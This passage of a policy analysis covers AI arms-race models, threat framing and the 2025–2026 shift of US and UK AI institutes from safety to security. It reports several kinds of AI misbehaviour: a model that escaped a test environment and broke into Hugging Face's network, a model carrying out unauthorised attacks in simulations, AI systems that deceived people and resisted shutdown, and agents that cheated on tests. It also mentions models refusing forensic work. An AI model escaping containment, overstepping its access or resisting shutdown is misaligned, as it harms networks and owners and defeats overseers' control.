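Ignorance of each other's capabilities is less attractive if the two sides want an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, in a survey of later race models, that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* never negotiate, so they have no use for information that would let them check on each other.

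Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a simpler choice, to pause or to race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely derived from surveys of AI researchers. They value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe at −*C*. If the catastrophe is costly enough, both states pause out of self-interest. In a middle range, which they call Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to do the same, as in the stag hunt. When the catastrophe seems less costly and the two states are nearly level, both race.

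The two models fit together neatly. Converted to the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, where a disaster is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, the enmity in Roussel's game is:

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*)

If the winner takes everything and officials ignore the harm a catastrophe would do, *W* is 1, *C* is 0 and enmity is 1. If they think a catastrophe would be as bad as a win would be good, *C* is 1 and enmity falls to 0.5. For two teams without information, that drop reduces the risk from one in two to zero. Officials who talk about the danger of losing to China raise *W*, while those who talk about the danger of losing control of AI raise *C* and make a race less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, in the extreme case where governments consider second place infinitely bad, they would rationally dismantle their safety guardrails.

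None of these models is evidence that officials' words change *e*, *W* or *C* in real governments. They also assume that the first powerful AI would settle the contest. If a rival could copy it within months, *W* would be small and nobody would have much reason to lower safety standards.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

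In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. By then the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, as well as missiles on submarines and a much larger bomber force.

Threat framing was only one reason Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts could not see how many missiles the Soviets had built, so they estimated how many Soviet industry could produce. The highest estimates tended to come from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet force was much smaller. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes,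 but he could not show them to the public because the flights were secret.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The administration asked Congress for more missiles the following month anyway, and the United States later deployed 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range weapons. Around the end of the decade, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based long-range missiles.

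It is more plausible that the false estimate sped up and enlarged the American buildup than that it set off a spiral. Eisenhower had already started the Minuteman programme, and the Soviet Union would probably have built a large force at some point. The American buildup also continued after officials knew the estimate was wrong, much as weak surveillance programmes continued despite the evidence against them.

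Fear of a surprise attack affected safety more directly. For years, officials accepted a risk of nuclear accidents because they thought the risk from the enemy was greater. The Air Force kept bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs on board so that a Soviet strike could not destroy them all on the ground. Some of these bombers crashed, in North Carolina in 1961, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but in Spain and Greenland their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. The Air Force stopped the flights after the Greenland crash.

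### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, uses threat framing to argue against an all-out race. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would try to stop it from gaining that control. They could spy on the project, sabotage it with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They oppose an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project because China would notice it and respond. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to build more chips at home.

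They also take loss of control seriously, warning that fear of a rival could push officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Unlike Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win the race and use its lead for safety, they want to make winning impossible.

In the two-player game, a reliable threat of sabotage would reduce the value of racing. If racing were worth only 1 whatever the other country did, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 1/4. Two countries that each saw a 0.5 chance of the other holding back would then hold back after all. The plan can therefore work between governments that distrust each other, which is its main attraction.

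But each government would have to detect a secret project in time and be able to stop it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think a government might take that risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. By then, however, both sides would have little time to think, and one might mistake an ordinary cyberattack for the start of a war.

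In a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Leicht questions its assumption that security agencies will soon run AI development. When Leicht wrote in early 2025, American military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the defence budget. President Trump had presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in terms of its civilian risks and benefits. The Chinese Communist Party was treating AI companies much as it treated carmakers, rather than managing them closely as it did weapons manufacturers. Leicht also doubts that a government could improve on an industry that already had customers, private capital and strong competition. Open government involvement might move the contest from commerce to military power and give both sides more reason to cut corners.

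Some of this evidence is now out of date. In September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the NSA was soon asking companies to pause research. Leicht may have been wrong about the obstacles, or right that people who treat securitisation as inevitable help bring it about. More capable AI would have attracted the security agencies in either case, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is better.

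Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argues that the belief used to justify a race to superintelligence also makes the race more likely to end in war. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong motive to attack before the project succeeds. A race would also increase the chance that everyone loses control of the technology. For these reasons, as Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, Katzke and Futerman regard the race as a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Two rational governments should prefer mutual restraint, but each has difficulty convincing the other that it will hold back. Inspections would help, but hidden research is much harder to find than a missile silo.

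### Regulation and military safety standards

Politicians can also use a foreign rival as an argument against safety rules at home. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. The episode is good evidence that politicians use this argument and that it doesn't always persuade legislators.

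Abiri tests the Regulation Sacrifice on its own terms by asking whether it would improve national security. For that to happen, the extra speed must produce a lasting lead, regulation must slow companies down substantially, and the lead must bring more security than the missing safeguards would have provided. Abiri rejects all three conditions, arguing that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation would make it easier for enemies to get help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

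The first objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly may think a lead of a few months is enough. The second relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, and a rule on car exhausts may be a poor guide to a rule that delays the release of an AI model. The third is the most convincing, since a terrorist can misuse an American model whether or not China has a better one.

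Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of a race for lower safety thresholds in military AI. They take their standard of comparison from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from a nuclear power station should never exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate the risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable.

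Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now cite the danger of human extinction as well as China, and have given established engineering terms such as "safety case" looser meanings. Traditional military testing checks whether a system is fit for a particular purpose. The AI Now Institute, which published their work, calls general tests of a model's capabilities and attempts to make it misbehave "a weak substitute" for this testing.

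Starr's limit is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person. Hendrycks and colleagues fear officials might accept a double-digit risk, meaning at least 1 in 10. That is at least a thousand times higher, and it would fall on everyone at once.

Starr's career also shows that an arms race doesn't have to lower safety standards, because Starr developed strict ones for civilian power stations during the nuclear race with the Soviet Union. In the same period, however, the Air Force was flying hydrogen bombs over Spain and Greenland. Rivalry seems to have weakened safety most where the military controlled the technology and the public knew little about it, which is closer to the situation of military AI.

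Changed vocabulary alone does not establish Khlaaf and Myers West's causal claim. The best proof would be an AI system that failed an established military test and entered service anyway, with records showing that officials made the exception because of China. Alternatively, officials may never have agreed on a limit for AI, in which case the companies filled a gap rather than lowering an existing standard.

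### Whether China would race anyway

If China is determined to build superintelligence first, American talk of a race is simply accurate, and pausing alone would lead the United States to the worst outcome in the game. In one version of this, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the country behind takes the opportunity to race.

China can compete. Abiri reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but that figure is old. The 90-day estimate from the cryptography dispute is more recent. The missile gap is therefore a poor parallel for capability, because this rival is close. The race models suggest that a narrow gap is dangerous, since the leader has little room for precautions and the follower has a real chance of winning.

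China's intentions are less clear. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese leaders do not obviously talk in public as if they wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently treated China as a rival in a race for world dominance either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

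The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, reads the evidence differently. It argued against a moratorium on superintelligence by pointing to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. That is strong evidence about Alibaba, but it doesn't necessarily show a government strategy, since several American companies had such plans without one. However, a government that planned to win a race would have good reason not to say so.

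American officials and executives have talked about beating China for years, so nobody has seen how China would behave toward an American government that was trying to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, a Chinese crash programme would not show that China had always intended one. The United States could lose its lead, however, if they are wrong and it waits for proof of China's intentions.

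Jervis suggested two ways to find out more at a tolerable risk. Inspections can give early warning that the other side is cheating, and a large agreement can be broken into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. Joint research on AI safety, which Rendall and colleagues favour, could be one such step, because it would help keep superintelligence under control whichever country built it first.

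Even after a complete agreement with China, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still compete to release the best model first, for commercial reasons that have little to do with China. *Racing to the Precipice* applies to them as well, and in most of its cases five teams take more risks than two. Talk of a foreign rival may matter most because it obstructs rules that would slow all the American companies equally.

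## The US centre, from safety institute to national security testing

The US centre is a direct test of whether fear of enemies changes a government institution created for AI safety. By December 2026 the centre had its third name and no permanent director, and its regular budget was still $10 million a year. Meanwhile, the NSA had gained the power to decide which AI models were capable enough at hacking to need special handling.

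### Founding and first change of name

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its May 2024 strategy aimed to advance the science of AI safety and covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release.

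Officials were already using threat language. In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce on AI and national security, partly to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce would test models for dangers ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to conventional military capabilities. Its members included the NSA and ten national laboratories, but the institute, which was part of a civilian standards agency, led the work as chair.

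Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. Under its current mission, as NIST describes it, the staff help develop voluntary security standards and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. They compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and search adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. They also coordinate with other agencies, including the intelligence services, and resist foreign regulation of American technology. The mission no longer mentions individual rights or the science of AI safety.

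The instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" puts alignment at a disadvantage, because misuse is easier to test. But the centre's work seems to have narrowed less than its mandate. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026. The centre's research blog has also covered AI agents that cheat on tests, a common sign that a model is pursuing the wrong aim.

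The centre's funding barely grew. Congress allocates it $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 funds to about $15 million, according to Transformer. It had less than a third as many staff as its British counterpart.

The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed Burns after four days, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge of the centre as well.

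### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos model made the government's testing arrangements look inadequate. Anthropic at first let only a limited group of companies and organisations use Mythos, to search for security flaws. Officials worried that criminals or foreign governments could use such a model to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

On 2 June 2026, after a postponement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 1 sets out its purpose, which combines a promise not to burden AI companies with a promise to confront "any and all threats to our country". The sections that follow assign the work:

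| Section | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a)–(c) | Defence, intelligence and homeland security officials | Give priority to defending government computers, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get better tools |
| 2(d) | The Treasury, with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 2(e)–(f) | Budget and personnel officials | Look for existing grant money and expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
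| 3(a) | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities |
| 3(b) | The same agencies | Design a voluntary scheme for early government access to models |
| 4 | The Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't get in each other's way, confirms that reported flaws are real, and decides which to repair first. Companies take part voluntarily. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse, and the section does nothing to resolve the conflict between the agency's two jobs.

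Section 3 created a new category, the "covered frontier model", without defining it. A company finishing a model that may be very good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is covered. Officials run classified tests, and the NSA director decides whether the results cross a classified threshold. If they do, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners that the government helps choose, such as banks or power companies. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

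The company can refuse at any point. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that voluntary participation could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also described a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security.

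The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that hid its aims from its developers but was mediocre at hacking would fall below any threshold based on them. The order also doesn't name the US centre. Commerce, through NIST, has a consulting role in designing the tests and the voluntary scheme. Before designating a model, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from Commerce. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

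The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

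Outside reviewers with access to secret files were important in ending the NSA's telephone programme, so the proposal addresses a real weakness. But the research centres work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of Anthropic and OpenAI than of the agency whose judgement they would be checking.

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in national security. Officials were to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and ensure that the systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability and controllability are close to alignment, but the requirement applies to the government's own tools and doesn't commit anyone to research.

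### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, when the voluntary scheme was ten days old and still only a plan, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter to the administration on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026).

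Commerce cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. It later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls. OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

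The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real, but objected that nobody could predict such a decision and that customers who feared losing an American model overnight would choose a Chinese one. After the suspension, the share price of a Chinese AI company under American trade restrictions roughly doubled. Other news may have contributed, but the senators' worry is reasonable. If customers do switch, a measure meant to keep an American capability from foreigners could strengthen America's main rival.

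The US centre seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access. It looks as though a few senior officials were improvising, rather than a security agency enforcing a doctrine.

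Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 under the White House restrictions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, linked the loss to an existing dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the administration had been concerned only about foreign hackers, it would have had good reason to let the NSA keep using the model.

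### What the centre stopped publishing

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the order. The centre could still test models and share its findings within government. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

That can't be literally true, because NIST lists several publications from after the June instruction:

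| Publication | Subject |
|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June | Chinese model |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute, July | Chinese model |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August | Chinese model |
| Practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, October | General guidance |
| Draft practices for evaluating uplift, November | General guidance |

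The last of these appeared two weeks after the ABC News story, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it to public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack.

The most recent assessment of an American model on the list is a joint test with the UK institute from late 2024, before Trump returned to office. A 2025 entry describes work with American developers, but the full model evaluations from that year onward are of Chinese systems. The June instruction may therefore have blocked the centre's planned reports on American models rather than ended a regular series.

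Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the centre's latest evaluations had dropped these findings. The centre continued to publish its findings about the same models' cyber abilities.

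Most likely, officials stopped public reports on American models, allowed technical reports on Chinese ones and left general guidance alone. Nobody in the administration has explained the distinction. The pause may instead have covered every model at first, with officials soon relaxing it for Chinese ones. Either way, the public can read the government's view of the weaknesses of Chinese models but not of American ones.

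Threat framing would produce that pattern, since a government facing an enemy hides its own side's weaknesses and publicises the enemy's. A wish to protect American companies from embarrassment, which worried some of the critics in the ABC News story, would produce it too. Neither explanation accounts well for the missing censorship findings, which would have made Chinese models look worse. Their absence is consistent with the mission's narrow focus on cyber and weapons risks. The secrecy also drew an objection from within Trump's own party when Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish again.

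How much alignment researchers lose depends on what the unpublished reports contained. A detailed method for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers, while a finding that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would help researchers far more than criminals. An instruction that covers whole reports doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Intelligence agencies in the autumn of 2026

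The administration completed its voluntary testing scheme in August. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. Companies that took part presumably knew the terms, but outsiders could not tell what the government had promised or asked for.

The NSA took a central part in the scheme. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies that had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go far beyond the order's covered frontier models. The agency had no power to compel companies, but a company that wanted government contracts would find it difficult to refuse.

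The NSA was also preparing a major reorganisation around five mission centres, with work planned to begin in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Paul Nakasone, a former director of the agency, said in an interview that the overhaul was "probably needed" because cyber threats were moving faster and competition in AI was growing (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He warned that success would depend on how well the agency carried it out, and on a workforce with many people close to retirement. The reorganisation is weak evidence of capability buildup until staff and money follow, and the NSA's detailed budget is secret.

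The centre got its third name, CAISSI, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. The change from CAISI had little to do with security. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center in the same way.

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Its remit includes keeping America ahead and improving the lives of all Americans, and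 it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies.

As DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, Clayton's position gives the head of the intelligence agencies a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy. That is unusual and fits the view that AI has become a security matter. But Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and at the time he had led the intelligence agencies for only a few months. Trump may have chosen a trusted regulator who happened to hold an intelligence post. Three of the four named members also have substantial experience or duties outside defence, so the membership alone doesn't show how the group will work.

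In the November story, which the Associated Press wrote and ABC News carried, two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. This second view has some basis, because the centre had lost influence while it reported only through Commerce. But an informal arrangement gives the centre no legal protection if its findings annoy the people it reports to.

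### The OpenAI incident and loss of control

Most of these arrangements concern people who might misuse AI, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network without anyone instructing them to. They had escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was running them for an internal test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose model it was using. The agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

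According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help with much of the forensic work. Safeguards against misuse therefore hampered the response to a model acting on its own.

Three months later, on 20 October, the centre, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on what they called control incidents. The NSA (2026) defined these as cases in which AI agents take significant actions with real effects "outside of the user's intent". Its examples were agents that get round restrictions on network use, move sensitive data to unauthorised systems, or find and exploit flaws to gain access. The guidance has ten practices to help organisations prepare for, detect, contain and report such incidents.

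The centre began working on loss of control in partnership with the counterintelligence agency. It is less clear whether the July incident was the reason. The AI Action Plan had already asked NIST to prepare for failures of AI systems, and on 14 May NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the assignment there in *AI Incident Management*, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. The workshop's findings, in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), cover attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

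The July incident probably influenced the October guidance, which concentrates on training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped. But the underlying task predates the incident, and the mission statement still doesn't mention loss of control. The guidance also treats the problem much as a security team treats an intruder, by detecting it and containing the damage, so an organisation could follow all ten practices without learning why its model left the test environment.

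Congress was considering a stronger civilian role before the incident. In late June the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a basis in law and raise its budget to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted a larger budget, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

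The draft Great American AI Act goes further and would authorise $100 million for the centre, which would license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As of July, the bill's two sponsors had not introduced it, and most Democrats disliked a provision overriding state laws. Some lawmakers have instead discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense departments, where it would have more security expertise but be further from its civilian origins.

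After the incident, the senators cited it in a letter arguing for a law with public standards. Unlike the June order, the letter explicitly names misalignment as a risk. But the senators still argue for regulation largely as a way to beat China, perhaps because the letter's recipients were more likely to listen to that argument.

### Why authority grew while the centre's budget did not

The US centre's record is evidence against the idea that a security mandate brings money. It gained a mission focused on adversaries in 2025, but its regular allocation stayed the same. The June order also relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the next budget.

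The security agencies gained authority. In 2024 the centre chaired the taskforce and the NSA was a member. By late 2026 the NSA director made the formal decision about dangerous models, and the centre's mission limited it to leading unclassified tests. Transformer reported in July that the centre might still have a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing scheme, but others now decide what happens to its findings.

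Capability buildup does not always need a large new budget. A codebreaking agency such as the NSA gains a capability when it gets a powerful hacking model weeks before the public, even if it hires nobody. The clearinghouse could also give it early knowledge of software flaws. The NSA could use either source for attacks, though there is no evidence that it has, and the order presents both as defensive.

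Deregulation explains part of the record, including the ban on licensing, the voluntary scheme, the centre's small budget and Trump's response to the July incident and similar ones. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", without saying how the government would check. But a government that only wanted to leave companies alone would not have taken two leading models offline for customers around the world. The largest companies do not all want a weak centre either, since OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

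Burns probably lost the director's job because of hostility to Anthropic, which may also have made officials quicker to act against Mythos and Fable over a jailbreak. But that hostility can't explain why OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 after talks with the government, or why the NSA wanted access to every company's models.

That summer, a possible route to misuse led to an immediate order, while a break-in by an unsupervised model led mainly to guidance and a request for self-policing. Threat framing could explain the difference, but so could hostility to Anthropic, since the first case involved Anthropic and the second OpenAI. CBS News noted another AI hacking incident in September, revealed by Anthropic. Trump addressed that month's call for self-policing to the leading companies in general, which suggests that hostility isn't the whole explanation.

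The danger itself may explain the timing of the NSA's new power better than any change in language. Threat language was already in use in 2024 and the adversary-focused mission was in place in 2025, but the NSA received the power only after Mythos had shown what such models could do. Threat framing is more useful for explaining who received it. The government already had a civilian centre with technical experts and agreements with developers, and could have given it more money and a secure building for classified work. Instead it gave the decision to an intelligence agency and limited the test to what an attacker could do with the model.

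## The UK institute before and after its change of name

The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before its American counterpart dropped the word "safety" from its name. It kept its chair, its chief scientist and its task of testing AI models, so its work before and after the change is fairly easy to compare. If a security mandate displaces alignment research, the institute should have done less of it after the change.

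### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computers, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

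Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other government programmes were dealing with bias. The institute doesn't seem to have given up much work on bias or free speech, since neither is the main subject of any of the 25 posts on its blog from the year before the change.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". Although a minister has obvious reasons to present a change of direction as continuity, the record supports the claim, since the institute was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in May 2024. If the work was about security all along, comparing the two periods tests the effect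 of a new name and some new partners, not of threat framing as a whole.

The government's announcement did not mention loss of control, but Kyle raised it in the letter, warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves". But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised an end to a decade of slow growth. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A few days earlier, in Paris, Vance had criticised safety regulation. A government that wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington had reasons to drop the word "safety" that had little to do with enemies.

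### Two objections

The Center for AI Policy feared that the UK institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", even though AI systems had already deceived people and resisted being shut down. It advised American policymakers that they could copy the new name as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and faults in the systems themselves.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the new partners. Khlaaf (2025) took the agreement with the defence laboratory as a sign that the UK institute would turn to military and intelligence uses of AI. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that it would investigate the dangers of those uses, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

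Kyle's letter gave the defence laboratory the narrower role of helping to assess what AI models can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the institute's research agenda leaves out the details. The concern about industry is better supported. The institute relies on companies to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Microsoft support its alignment grants. So far this hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

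### Money, staff and research areas

The institute has grown a great deal under both names. The figures it has published at different times are not a full yearly series, but they give the outline:

| Date | Staff and money | Research areas |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October 2023 | First tests of models before release |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | Cyber, chemical and biological dangers, AI agents, safeguards |
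| May 2025 | "World's largest government team" in its field, by its own account | Cyber and criminal misuse, sensitive science, autonomous systems, social effects, safeguards, alignment and control |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | Much the same |

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years the money covers. If spread evenly over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget from £66 million to about £106 million.

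The institute received more than a quarter of a £415 million package for AI security. A biosecurity programme received £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. A centre that will search for flaws in the country's computer systems received £70 million, and a cyber defence programme received £60 million. Much of this spending is capability buildup, though the surveillance it funds is of biological threats rather than people. The security framing brought in money in the UK, unlike in the United States. The Treasury said the institute would spend its share on testing, research and technical standards, but did not set aside any of it for alignment.

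### What the research agenda added

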